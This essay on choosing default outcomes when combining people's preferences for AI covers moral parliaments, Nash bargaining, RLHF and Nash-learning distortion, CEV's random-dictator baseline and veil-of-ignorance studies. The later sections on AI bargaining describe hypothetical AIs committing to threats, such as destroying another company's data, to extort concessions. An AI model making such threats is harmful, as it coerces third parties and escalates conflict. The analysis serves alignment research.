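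Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, ran into this problem with its Moral Parliament Tool, which represents worldviews as delegates who decide how to divide a budget among charitable projects. Its modellers first set the default by giving each worldview its own share of the budget to spend as it liked. Each usually had a project that suited it very well and preferred funding that to any joint plan, so they rarely compromised. When the modellers used a neutral zero as the default instead, the worldviews did compromise, but many would have preferred their own share of the money.

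Compromise was rare because people with very different values can find few projects that each side considers even half as good as its own favourite. If two groups with different worldviews have $100 each and pool their money, the joint project gets $200. Each group will therefore agree only if it considers a dollar spent on that project at least half as valuable as a dollar spent on its own favourite. The threshold is higher than half if each extra dollar does less good than the last.

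Parties have more room for compromise when they would otherwise work against each other. If one donor supports gun rights and another supports gun control, their donations may cancel out, so both can do better by giving to Oxfam instead, even if neither rates it highly. But when the default depends on what the parties do to each other, they also have a reason to make threats.

A default that is terrible according to one view can give another view far too much influence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt weight each view by the person's confidence in it, using that confidence as an exponent on the view's gain over the default. This doesn't always prevent a view held with 1% confidence from determining the result. Suppose the default is a catastrophe according to the view held with 99% confidence. On that view, policy A gains 1,004 points and policy B gains 1,000. On the 1% view, A gains 1 point and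 B gains 2. Policy B wins, because doubling the 1% view's gain outweighs reducing the other view's gain by 0.4%, even after the weighting. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the general condition for such a result, though they are not certain that it is always a mistake to follow an unlikely view on which the stakes are enormous.

They also note that bargaining among moral theories is only a metaphor, so no fact settles what would happen if the theories failed to agree. The default could be the outcome of doing nothing, a lottery in which each theory chooses with a probability equal to the person's confidence in it, or the worst available result for each theory. The last option requires care even though it seems neutral, as one of their examples shows. A grant-maker receives applications for cash transfers, leaflets promoting veganism, control of an infectious disease, and painful experiments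 on rats. The grant-maker is torn between a utilitarian view that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans.

| | All-species view | Humans-only view | Product without the rat application | Product with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 | 0 | 600 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disease control | 15 | 9 | 45 | 585 |
| Rat experiments | −50 | 0 | – | 0 |

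If the two views have equal weight, disease control wins unless someone proposes the rat experiments. That proposal has no chance of winning, but it lowers the all-species view's worst result from 10 to −50, and the money then goes to cash transfers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest ignoring any option that is no better than another for either view and worse for at least one. This would exclude the rat experiments. An AI that can do almost anything has an enormous number of terrible options, so it would need a restriction like this.

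### What happens without a default

Designers who dropped the default would lose the guarantee that everyone benefits. An option that gave the global worldview 40 points and took 5 from the local one would have a higher total than either A or B, but people with the local worldview would do better by refusing to take part. This loss is serious if the aim is to persuade rival companies or countries to support one AI instead of fighting over several.

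Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, describe a rule without a disagreement point. It scores each person's worst option 0 and their best option 1, then adds up the scores. They prove that this kind of rule follows from a small set of conditions, including that society's preferences are consistent, treat people alike and respect unanimous preferences.

The result then depends on which options set the ends of the scale. In an example taken from David Pearce, the first of two plans gives four of the five children in a kindergarten 1,001 toys each, but the fifth child dies. Under the second plan, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth lives. If only these two plans count, the first wins by 4 to 1. If the scale also includes outcomes in which each of the other children dies, one extra toy is worth almost nothing, and the second plan wins by about 5 to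 4.

Options A and B tie if only they set the scale, because each is one worldview's best option and the other's worst. If the scale also includes the status quo, B wins by 1.6 to 1.5. If it includes the worst possible outcome, A wins by about 2.0 to 1.7. So after dropping the disagreement point, we still have to choose a baseline, this time to set the scale, and we lose the protection the disagreement point gave.

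### One large bargain or many small ones

An AI that settles each disagreement separately can do much worse than one that settles them all together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who is evenly split between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. The choice about money matters far more under total utilitarianism, and the choice about killing matters far more under common-sense morality.

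If Jenny bargains over everything at once, she kills nobody and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, an outcome that scores 9 points under each theory. If she treats the decisions separately, she flips a coin for each under Nash's rule, and the expected score is 0 under each theory. An AI that answers one request at a time is in a similar position. It could perhaps follow a general policy that the parties had agreed on in advance, but nobody can foresee every request, and small changes in how designers group the decisions could change the result.

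Nash's rule also treats some very different results as equally fair. Suppose two equally weighted views disagree about where to spend a budget, and the value of each cause rises in proportion to the money it gets. With each view's worst result as the default, an even split gets the highest score under the rule, but so does a coin flip that gives everything to one side. Most people who want to split the money would reject the coin flip, and they would probably object more strongly if the long-run future were at stake.

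Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of averaging, in which the theories' scales are first made comparable, for example by giving them the same range. However, they were looking for the best way for one person to handle doubt between theories, which doesn't require other people's cooperation. An AI's designers may need the cooperation of people who disagree with them, which is a reason to give bargaining more weight in their case.

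### Comparing preference training with an ideal

Researchers in social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, often use an ideal baseline instead of a default. They measure how close a method comes to the highest average utility possible with full knowledge of what people want.

Most language models learn from people who compare two responses and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a score to each response, as if a single typical user had made all the choices, and trains the model to produce responses with high scores. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure what this loses when users differ. A method's distortion is the worst case, over all possible populations of users, of

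best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained model.

A distortion of 1 would be perfect. They assume that each user values every response between 0 and 1, and prefers response x to response y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))).

The number β measures how reliably people pick what they value more. When β is 5, a user who values one response at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. If the two values differ by only 0.1, the user picks the better one 62% of the time.

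These comparisons lose information about how much people care. Suppose 19% of users value x at 1 and y at 0, while the other 81% value x at 0 and y at 0.1. With β at 5, y wins 50.5% of the comparisons, so RLHF favours it. But x has an average utility of 0.19 and y only 0.081, so the model achieves less than half the possible average utility. The same 50.5% could also come from a population where everyone valued x at 0 and y at about 0.004, in which case y would be the right choice. If each user compares only one pair, no training method can tell these populations apart.

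Some distortion is therefore unavoidable. Gölz and colleagues prove the following bounds for large values of β.

| | Free to choose any response | Must stay close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about β, at most of order β² | At least exponential in β, or without any limit |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Any method, with one comparison per user | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |

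Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut that skips the separate scoring step, has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. RLHF's distortion can grow without limit when the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently.

Nash learning from human feedback is named for Nash's work on equilibrium and has no disagreement point. It treats training as a game between two models, each trained to produce responses that users prefer to the other's. At equilibrium, neither can do better by changing its responses. Gölz and colleagues show that this method achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee when each user compares one pair of responses. With β at 10, average utility would be at least about a fifth of the best possible. This worst-case bound doesn't measure how often real users disagree in such damaging ways.

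A method with a better guarantee on average utility doesn't necessarily produce better compromises. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that RLHF ranks responses by how often they beat a randomly chosen alternative, provided it has enough data and can score every response freely. This is the Borda rule from voting theory. It tends to favour broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones, though critics say it also favours bland responses.

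In the example of the three plans, with β at 5, the growth plan beats the balanced plan in 50.2% of comparisons and the conservation plan in 60%, so Nash learning always chooses the growth plan. RLHF chooses the balanced plan, because it beats a random rival 58% of the time, compared with 55% for the growth plan. The balanced plan also has the higher average utility. But RLHF chooses it only because the conservation plan is among the candidates. If the growth and balanced plans were the only candidates, RLHF would choose the growth plan. The pool of candidate responses therefore acts as another baseline.

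Collecting more information from each person may help more than changing the training method. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. Total utility is the same for both, but the product of utilities is higher for the first. Developers can't detect that difference from one comparison per person. Under mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what types of users there are, and developers could then maximise the total, the product or some other measure. To use Nash's bargaining solution, they would still have to choose a default.

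### The original model as a built-in status quo

In preference training, developers usually start from a reference model, which has already learned to write, and penalise or limit how far the new model's responses move away from it. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the new model makes responses much more common than they were. Gölz and colleagues compare a training method only with models that stay within the same limit. Their ideal is therefore the best result achievable within that limit, which may be far from the best result overall.

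For example, suppose one response has an average utility of 1, all others have 0.1, and the reference model gives the good response 1% of the time. If the divergence is limited to 0.5, the new model can give the good response at most about 22% of the time. Average utility is then 0.30, although the best response is worth 1. A training method that reached 0.30 would have no distortion by this standard. If the reference model had given the good response 10% of the time, the same limit would have allowed about 50%, and average utility would have reached 0.55.

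The limit also changes which training method looks acceptable. RLHF only has to identify the best response when there is no limit, but under one the model has to spread a limited amount of change over many responses, so errors in estimating how much better one response is than another can do more damage. Nash learning's guarantee holds for any reference model and any limit.

A model that moves too far from the reference model can exploit errors in the scores and lose abilities it had, so there are good reasons to stay close. But the people who disagree about the target didn't agree to start from the reference model, and views that are rare in it are harder to bring out later.

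The reference model also doesn't protect each party from loss, as a disagreement point does in a bargain. The limit applies only to how much the responses change, so a minority can end up worse off than it was with the reference model while average utility rises. Developers could prevent this by adding a floor for each group, like the floors that Wojtowicz and colleagues set relative to a coin flip. That would make the reference model a true default, and groups it already served well could then block changes that others needed.

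## Extrapolating humanity's wishes from a random-dictator baseline

A developer who trains a model on people's choices also trains it on their ignorance and haste. A more ambitious plan is to have a superintelligence act on the wishes people would have if they knew more and thought better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to study the risks of superintelligence, proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), and it is usually called CEV.

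Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia entry written largely by Yudkowsky, explains the idea with an example. A friend asks for orange juice without knowing that the juice in the fridge is poisoned. Someone who knows this and wants to help will bring something else, because the friend would ask for something else if they knew too. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this reasoning to everyone alive. The AI works out what people would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider every argument, and understood and controlled themselves better. It then acts only where most of them would agree. For example, it would stop a machine from turning people into paperclips, since nearly everyone would presumably object to that, but it would let people choose their own pizza toppings.

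CEV is meant as an ideal. Arbital recommends it only to developers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated target, and advises against it for their first such system. CEV is attractive because people can accept it before they agree on what is right, just as two physicists can disagree about the mass of the electron but agree on how to measure it. But well-informed people may still want incompatible things, and a procedure for settling their conflicts needs a starting point.

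### A parliament with a lottery behind it

The procedure on Arbital's page is a moral parliament, which Bostrom (2009) proposed in *Moral uncertainty* for a person unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets seats in proportion to the person's confidence in it. The delegates bargain before they vote, believing that an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning, but the option with the most votes always wins. The deception stops a bloc with 51% of the seats from ignoring everyone else during the negotiations.

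Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, illustrate this with Kira, who is ordering dinner. Forty of her hundred delegates care only about human welfare and favour the pork pie. Thirty care about vertebrates and favour linguine with clams, ten care about all animals and favour lentil curry, and twenty forbid only pork. Newberry and Ord expect the curry to win. Few delegates rank it first, but none strongly objects to it, and those who strongly object to the other dishes will make concessions to avoid them.

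Yudkowsky proposed giving every human being a delegate. If the delegates reach no agreement, each votes for the future preferred by the person it represents. They therefore negotiate against a random-dictator default, as though the alternative to agreement were a lottery in which one randomly chosen person decides everything.

A random-dictator baseline looks fair because everyone has the same chance of being the dictator. Brandt, Lederer and Romen explain that a 1977 theorem by Allan Gibbard implies that only random dictatorships ensure both that nobody can gain by misstating their preferences and that the lottery never picks an option when another would be better for someone and worse for no one. This advantage disappears once bargaining changes the outcome, because people can then gain by pretending to want something that others fear. An AI that could read people's real wishes would detect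 the pretence, but some people may really want what others fear.

Equal chances are also far from what people would get without a deal. A commenter on Arbital's page objects that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator. If the purpose is to secure everyone's cooperation, the people who can build or block the AI may want a default that better reflects their present power.

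### What one per cent could demand

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg (2023) imagines a small group of fanatics who regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt these heretics as much as possible. Because the fanatics sincerely want this, their delegates will vote for maximum punishment unless the other delegates offer them something better.

Let a good future be worth 1 to everyone else, a future with nothing in it for them 0, and maximum punishment −H. If the fanatics make up a fraction f of humanity, the default is worth

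(1 − f) × 1 + f × (−H).

With 1% fanatics and a punishment 100 times as bad as a good future is good, this comes to 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so the other 99% would be better off accepting a guaranteed future worth nothing to them. The fanatics can demand everything in exchange for not hurting anyone, provided they would rather have everything than a 1% chance of carrying out the punishment.

With H at 1,000, the default is worth −9.01, and the 99% would accept some guaranteed suffering, which Cederborg calls the lesser punishment, to escape it. This punishment can be arbitrarily bad as long as the AI can think of something much worse, which a superintelligence presumably could. Smaller groups need a worse threat, so one person in a million could demand everything only if H were about a million.

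The calculation gives the most that the 99% would concede, but they might not have to concede that much. Suppose the parties divide the future to maximize the Nash product, with each group's gain weighted by its size, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt weight moral theories. Suppose also that each group's welfare is proportional to its share of the future, and that the fanatics would value owning all of it almost as much as punishing everyone.

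| Punishment (H) | Value of the default to the 99% | Most the 99% would concede | Fanatics' share under the Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1% of the future | 1% |
| 50 | 0.49 | 51% | 1.5% |
| 100 | −0.01 | All of it | 2% |
| 1,000 | −9.01 | All of it, plus some punishment | 11% |
| 9,900 | −98.01 | All of it, plus much worse punishment | 100% |

A fixed rule for dividing the gains would therefore make the extortion much less profitable at first, but the fanatics' share would still rise steadily with the harm they want to do. The parliament's delegates have no such rule and bargain freely, so the result could fall anywhere between the last two columns.

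The 99% would also be giving in to a threat that nobody could carry out. The option with the most support wins the real vote, so the fanatics would lose. They have power only because the designers gave the delegates a false belief about how the vote works.

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a 2023 note on Arbital's page. He wrote that fanatics of this kind could "steal the entire future", and called this "more-than-sufficient reason not to start from random-dictator as a negotiation baseline". He thinks the problem arises because the same resources can often do far more harm than good. He added that anyone who can't reliably spot such a flaw isn't smart enough to implement CEV, and that this might include himself.

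Bostrom's original parliament has the same flaw, but it rarely matters there. Someone torn between several moral theories is unlikely to find a theory plausible if it demands that others suffer. But among billions of people, some probably do want others to suffer, although nobody knows how many still would after extrapolation.

### Other ways to count wishes

Telling the delegates the truth about the vote would take away the fanatics' power, but it would again let a majority harm a minority, which the deception was meant to prevent. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) describes a united 51% who would mildly enjoy seeing an AI hurt the other 49%. In ordinary politics they would probably leave the minority alone, because persecution could start a civil war. With a superintelligence on their side they would face no such risk, and under majority rule they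 would get their way.

Adding up people's preferences doesn't necessarily help either. To stop people from gaining influence through larger scores, an AI could rescale each person's scores to have a variance of 1 across the possible futures. Cederborg's counterexample is Bob, who scores one future 1 and all the others 0. With N possible futures, the standard deviation of Bob's scores is about 1/√N, so rescaling widens the gap between his favourite and the rest to about √N. For someone who likes half the futures and dislikes the other half, the gap is 2. If there are 10²⁰ possible futures, Bob outvotes five billion such people, even if they all consider his favourite the worst possible outcome.

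### Choosing a threat

A party can gain by threatening harm even without fanatics or a lottery. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his earlier bargaining theory to situations in which the parties can threaten each other. In the first stage, each party commits to what it will do if the talks fail, and the two threats together determine the disagreement point. In the second stage, the parties bargain from that point as in the earlier theory.

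With money to divide, the result is simple. If the parties can earn M together and would get d₁ and d₂ after a breakdown, each receives its disagreement payoff plus half the remaining surplus. The first party's share is

d₁ + (M − d₁ − d₂)/2 = (M + d₁ − d₂)/2.

A party can therefore raise its share either by improving its own fallback or by worsening the other party's. Suppose two companies can earn $10,000 together and nothing apart, so they get $5,000 each. If the first finds a way to cost the second $1,000 at no cost to itself, its share rises to $5,500, even though it never carries out the threat. If carrying out the threat would cost the first company $400, its share would still rise to $5,300. A threat raises a party's share whenever carrying it out would hurt the other party more.

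In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor warns that such a rule rewards everyone for inventing nastier ways to hurt each other. Each company in the example would pay up to $500 for the weapon. If both get it, the threats cancel out, the split returns to $5,000 each, and both have wasted the money.

One objection to Nash's model is that a company might not carry out such a threat. Once talks have failed, it gains nothing by spending $400 to hurt the other company, so the threat works only if something binds it to follow through. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, extended the analysis to parties who meet repeatedly and can sign contracts, and found that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's one-off game. AI systems may be able to bind themselves more firmly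 than people can, which would make threats more credible.

### Ruling out hostile wishes

Cederborg's own fix is to restrict which wishes the AI takes into account. A wish about a particular person would count only if it showed concern for that person's well-being or the person approved of counting it. The fanatics could then no longer ask for the heretics to suffer, so the heretics would have no reason to make concessions to them.

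This seems the most direct answer to the thought experiment, but the boundary would be hard to draw. Many wishes about shared laws and resources are indirectly about other people. A fanatic may sincerely believe that punishment is good for the soul, and a murderer would probably not approve of counting other people's wish to see murderers locked up. The rule also protects only the people whose wishes the AI consults. Someone could still ask it to create new minds and torment them, which would also hurt anyone who cares about those minds.

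Others have suggested keeping the lottery but allowing only Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligence. No heretic could then end up worse off than in that world. But this gives a veto to anyone who resents other people's gains. Suppose one person loses a point whenever anyone else gains one. That person must receive at least half of all the gains just to break even, however many other people there are. With two such people, let a and b be their own gains and r everyone else's combined. Neither loses only if

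a ≥ b + r and b ≥ a + r.

Adding the two conditions gives 0 ≥ 2r, so the rest of humanity can gain nothing. Cederborg goes further, arguing that in a large group every possible action by a powerful AI, including inaction, would make things worse for someone. One person may be outraged if the AI fails to punish a heretic, and the heretic will certainly object to the punishment. Better information might soften such views, but the rule is fragile because two stubborn people among eight billion can make it fail.

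Arbital's page describes a further safeguard, which Yudkowsky devised in case most people turn out to be deeply selfish. The AI would first extrapolate everyone's wishes. It would then check, in effect, whether the project's contributors, with their own wishes extrapolated, would find the result too horrible to allow. If so, it would start again without the parts of people's wishes that, given unchecked power, would show no concern for others. The contributors would then vote on the new result, and the AI would shut down if they rejected it too.

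This would probably exclude the fanatics. The justification on Arbital is that people who would happily override everyone else have no grounds to complain when others override them. But the safeguard gives a small group a veto over humanity's future, and in the case it was designed for, it might discard the wishes of 90% of people.

### Starting from everyone's death

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested using everyone's death as the default. This is also the true disagreement point if the realistic alternative to an aligned superintelligence is a misaligned one that kills everybody. This default does not include punishment, and it guarantees everyone an outcome at least as good as death. In the earlier example, if death is worth 0 to both groups, the fanatics' share under the weighted Nash product falls to 1% for any value of H.

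Spite can still get someone a larger share. Suppose Ann and Ben have 10 units of resources to divide. Ben's welfare is his own share, but Ann's is her share minus his. If both have zero welfare without a deal and Ben's share is b, the Nash product is (10 − 2b) × b. It is highest when b is 2.5, so Ann's resentment of what Ben has gets her 7.5 units.

Kosoy therefore proposes bargaining twice. In the first round, the AI treats each person as if everyone else were already having whatever experiences that person would most like them to have. In symbols, it replaces person i's utility u_i with

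max over x′ of u_i(x_i, x′, y),

where x_i stands for that person's own experiences, x′ for other people's, and y for everything that nobody experiences directly. Ann can no longer improve her score by making Ben's life worse, so she bargains only for her own share, and the two get 5 units each. That result becomes the default for the second round, which uses their real preferences. Ann can now get more only by offering Ben something he wants at least as much, and since they have only the 10 units, the even split stands.

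Critics have pointed out several gaps. Ann may want to experience a perfect simulation of Ben suffering, which would count as part of her own experience. Her representative could also pretend that she would rather die than accept an even split, which would eliminate that option. If enough representatives did this, no option would remain, and everyone would get the default. Representatives have even more reason to bluff if failed talks would really lead to something milder than death. Kosoy concedes that the AI might have to leave out some people with extreme preferences, which brings back the problem of deciding who counts as obstinate.

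### Fallbacks that people would really choose

Diffractor's alternative excludes threats that nobody would want to carry out. Each party's fallback must be its best response to the other's if talks break down. The company that would have to spend $400 to hurt its rival has no reason to do so once talks have failed, so its threat is excluded and the split returns to $5,000 each.

More precisely, Diffractor requires the fallbacks to form a correlated equilibrium. The parties follow a shared signal, as drivers follow a traffic light, and neither would gain by ignoring it. Computers can find such equilibria quickly, but there are usually many, and some favour one side. For instance, if a party neither gains nor loses by hurting its rival, then hurting it and leaving it alone are both best responses. Diffractor admits to having no principled way to choose among the equilibria. With more than two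 parties, what a coalition could get on its own is also unclear, because it depends on whether everyone else cooperates or fights.

One commenter doubts that this kind of threat is irrational. A party that can commit in advance may do best by choosing a harmful fallback, because the other side will then give in. The rule would also give parties a reason to change their preferences before the talks, since a company that came to enjoy hurting its rival, for example, would have a threat that passed the test.

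Cederborg's fanatics already satisfy Diffractor's rule, because hurting heretics is their best response to anything the heretics do. The rule would therefore leave their threat in place. It protects against people who use harm as a tactic, but not against people who want it for its own sake.

### Making threats less destructive

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer propose a different approach, called a safe Pareto improvement. The parties leave open who should give in and change how their representatives play the game, so that each party does at least as well as it would have in the original game, however that game would have gone.

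One way to do this is to give an AI a surrogate goal, something harmless that it treats as if it were valuable in negotiations. Suppose the first company's AI demands $500 and threatens to destroy data worth $1,000 to the second company, which would cost the first AI $400. The second company's AI pays nine times in ten, and when it refuses, the first AI destroys the data. If the second company has trained its AI to protect a worthless file as it would protect the data, the first AI can threaten to delete the file instead, which would cost nothing.

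| Average result per threat | Threat against the data | Threat against the worthless file |
|---|---|---|
| First company | +$410 | +$450 |
| Second company | −$550 | −$450 |

Both companies do better, and nobody has to predict or change who gives in. But the second company still loses $450, because the baseline is the original game, which includes the extortion. It could also end up worse off if threats became more common once they cost nothing to carry out, so the change is safe only if both AIs otherwise behave as they would have without it. A surrogate goal also would not help against Cederborg's fanatics, who want real suffering and would not accept a deleted file as a substitute.

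*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) examines how such arrangements might fit into real negotiations between AIs. In the model, two AIs first commit to bargaining programs and then let those programs negotiate, perhaps over computing power, a legal settlement or the values of a jointly trained successor. Each program can take the other into account. For example, it might demand everything if it can prove that the other will give in, and otherwise insist on at least half. If one AI has committed to taking at least 50% and the other to taking 70%, the talks fail and both follow their fallback plans.

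Either AI could avoid this by looking at the other's commitment first. But the other then has a reason to demand more from anyone who looks, so each may prefer to commit blindly and risk a conflict. DiGiovanni therefore drops the usual assumption that the parties will reach an equilibrium. The disagreement point may then actually occur, so making it less destructive is valuable even if the split stays unfair.

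DiGiovanni counts safe Pareto improvements among the most promising ways to reduce conflict between AIs. Developers could fine-tune a surrogate goal into an AI and use interpretability tools, which examine an AI's inner workings, to prove to the other side that the goal is there. They would have to do this before the other side commits to threatening the real target. DiGiovanni's model covers only two AIs at a time and assumes that their commitments are fully credible, so it doesn't show how well this would work among many AIs that can't verify one another.

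When separately owned AIs bargain, each developer has to take the other side's threats as given. The designers of a single AI for all of humanity are freer, because there is no original game unless they create one. They can choose a default without punishment, and would have little reason to include a threat and then try to make it harmless.

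## Choosing rules for AI behind a veil of ignorance

Anyone designing a bargain for all of humanity has to decide what people get if it fails. The veil of ignorance removes the need for that decision, because people who don't know their own position can't hold out for terms that favor it.

It is less clear what people would choose. John Harsanyi and John Rawls each thought that all rational people behind the veil would agree on one rule, but they disagreed about which. In the opening example, Harsanyi's rule selects policy P, which gives leaders 9 points, followers 5 and outsiders 3, while Rawls's selects Q, which gives everyone 5.

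### Average utility or the worst position

Harsanyi's chooser assumes an equal chance of turning out to be anyone, then maximises expected utility as a rational gambler would. With n people, a policy x is worth

Σ u_i(x) / n,

which is average utility. If the population is fixed, this ranks policies exactly as total welfare does, so the choice of baseline can't affect it.

The rule doesn't have to favour unequal policies, because it averages utility, not money. Suppose P's numbers are incomes of $90,000, $50,000 and $30,000, and Q pays everyone $50,000. The table shows the guaranteed income that a chooser would value as highly as an equal chance of each of P's three incomes.

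| Chooser's attitude to risk | Certain income worth as much as P | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Values every extra dollar equally | $56,700 | P |
| Values every doubling of income equally | $51,300 | P |
| More cautious (utility is −1/income) | $46,600 | Q |
| Looks only at the worst case | $30,000 | Q |

Harsanyi's chooser can therefore pick the equal policy if people dislike risk enough. But when the numbers measure utility, as in the original example, they already include that dislike, so the chooser picks the policy with the higher average.

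Rawls does not assume that people behind the veil have an equal chance of landing in each position. His veil hides those odds, along with each person's class, race, talents, generation, religion and idea of a good life. Because the parties are choosing the basic institutions they will live under permanently, he thinks they would make sure the worst position is tolerable before gambling on anything better. They would agree first on equal basic liberties, and then allow only inequalities that are attached to positions open to all and work "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society", in the wording quoted in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*.

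Harsanyi replied in 1975 that looking only at the worst case leads to absurd decisions. Someone in New York who is offered a dull job there and a much better one in Chicago would have to take the dull job, because the plane to Chicago might crash. The same rule would reject a policy that gives two groups 100 points and the third 4.9 in favor of Q, which gives everyone 5. Harsanyi argued that refusing to assign probabilities doesn't help, because a person who follows this rule acts as if they were almost certain to end up in the worst position.

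Rawls replied that he had meant the rule only for society's basic structure, not for everyday risks. This reply has some force for superintelligence, where the choice might be permanent and nobody knows the odds, but much less for an AI assistant that people can reprogram next month. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) notes that critics have asked how anyone could know that all rational people would accept either rule. The disagreement between Harsanyi and Rawls is a reason for doubt, since both reasoned carefully from similar starting points.

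### Bargaining without a fallback

Under both theories, the chooser has no reason to reward a group for having a good fallback. In the earlier example, two groups divided 100 points, and the group that could count on 40 without a deal got 70. Behind the veil, nobody knows which group they belong to. Rawls's chooser prefers a guaranteed 50 to a rule that may yield only 30. Harsanyi's chooser is indifferent if the points measure utility, but prefers the even split if the points are money and the chooser is risk-averse.

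The same goes for threats. A weapon that moves $500 from one company to the other has no expected benefit for a person who is equally likely to own either company, and building it costs money. The veil therefore removes the incentive for extortion, which was a serious problem for a bargain based on everyone's extrapolated wishes.

### Choosing a rule for an AI assistant

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested which rules people actually choose for AI. They recruited 2,508 participants for five online studies and kept the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, with fields of different density and help from an AI assistant. The other three players were really bots.

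Participants anonymously chose one of two rules for the assistant: collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping in the densest fields, or collect trees for the players who started out worst off. A larger harvest earned a larger bonus. Participants were randomly assigned to learn which field they had either before or after choosing.

| Study | Participants | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off (95% interval) | Odds ratio for keeping the choice against self-interest (95% interval) |
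|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic version | 239 | 9.3 (2.7–37.6) | 8.6 (2.3–34.0) |
| 2. Larger repeat | 890 | 2.6 (1.5–4.5) | 3.8 (1.9–7.7) |
| 3. Real-time game | 891 | 2.2 (1.2–4.0) | 3.3 (1.1–10.5) |
| 4. Players told the others were bots | 253 | 4.5 (1.4–16.8) | Not significant |
| 5. Rules labelled only "A" and "B" | 235 | Not significant | Not significant |

The odds ratios compare people behind the veil with people who knew which field was theirs. If half of the informed participants had chosen to help the worst-off, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72% of those behind the veil did. The two large, preregistered studies are a better guide to the size of the effect than the first study.

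The last column comes from a follow-up question. After the harvest, each participant got a new random field and was asked which rule they would want for another round. In study 2, among people who had chosen to help the worst-off and now had a reason to switch, 66% of the veil group kept their choice, compared with 30% of the informed group. Among people who had chosen to maximise the harvest and would no longer benefit from that rule, only 29% of the veil group and 33% of the informed group kept it.

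This fits Rawls's expectation that people would stand by their choice once the veil lifted. But the extra round was hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by sticking to the rule. Many informed participants with poor fields had probably chosen to help the worst-off because they were the worst-off themselves, so they weren't abandoning a principle when they changed their choice after getting a better field. The veil may therefore reveal who already cares about fairness more than it strengthens anyone's commitment to it.

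Weidinger and colleagues also examined why people made their choices. In study 1, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil. Attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% and political views for at most 2.5%. These results don't fit Harsanyi's gambler or Rawls's cautious chooser very well, since both act out of self-interest. However, people gave their reasons after choosing, and the bonus was at most £1.50, which is too small for risk to matter much. In study 4, people knew the other players were bots, to whom nobody owes fairness, but still favoured the worst-off.

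The experiment used a thin veil. Participants did not know their field, but they knew their politics, religion and income, and they had only two rules to choose from. They lived in the United Kingdom, and in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (PsyPost, 2023), the researchers said they would like to see whether the results hold in other regions and cultures. Earlier studies of the veil, which were not about AI, took place in India, Sweden and the United States.

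People may also choose differently when they have more options. In an experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, groups of five students discussed four rules for distributing income and had to agree unanimously on one. Afterwards, a random draw determined each student's income class and payment. Of 34 groups, 23 chose to maximise average income above a guaranteed minimum. One group chose to maximise the lowest income, and one chose to maximise the average with no minimum.

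### Language models behind the veil

In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated this experiment with groups of AI agents instructed to act like college students. Their main run used Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and they then tried other models and languages.

| Groups | Highest minimum | Highest average | Average with a minimum | Average with limited inequality | No agreement |
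|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 human groups | 1 | 1 | 23 | 2 | 7 |
| 33 Gemini groups | 0 | 1 | 29 | 0 | 3 |
| 33 groups using other US models | 4 | 2 | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| 33 groups using Chinese models | 14 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| 34 groups working in Spanish | 0 | 0 | 17 | 2 | 15 |

The agents mostly agreed with the students, and the Gemini groups were more uniform. But the Chinese models chose Rawls's priority for the lowest income almost as often as the compromise, and agents working in Spanish failed to agree nearly half the time. The agents' earnings were only numbers in a prompt, and the models had probably been trained on text about Rawls and perhaps about this experiment. *Fairness Behind the Veil*, a smaller comparison of four open models by Dong, Ma and colleagues, found that phi4 leaned towards equality, while gemma3 favoured utilitarian or riskier outcomes.

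These results bear on a proposal to use language models as impartial choosers. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, points out that people can't really forget who they are, whereas a language model has no class, nationality or childhood. It has learned from descriptions of many lives, which Neuman calls a "view from everywhere". He also warns that educated English-language writing is overrepresented in the training data, and that later training may reward a model for sounding fair.

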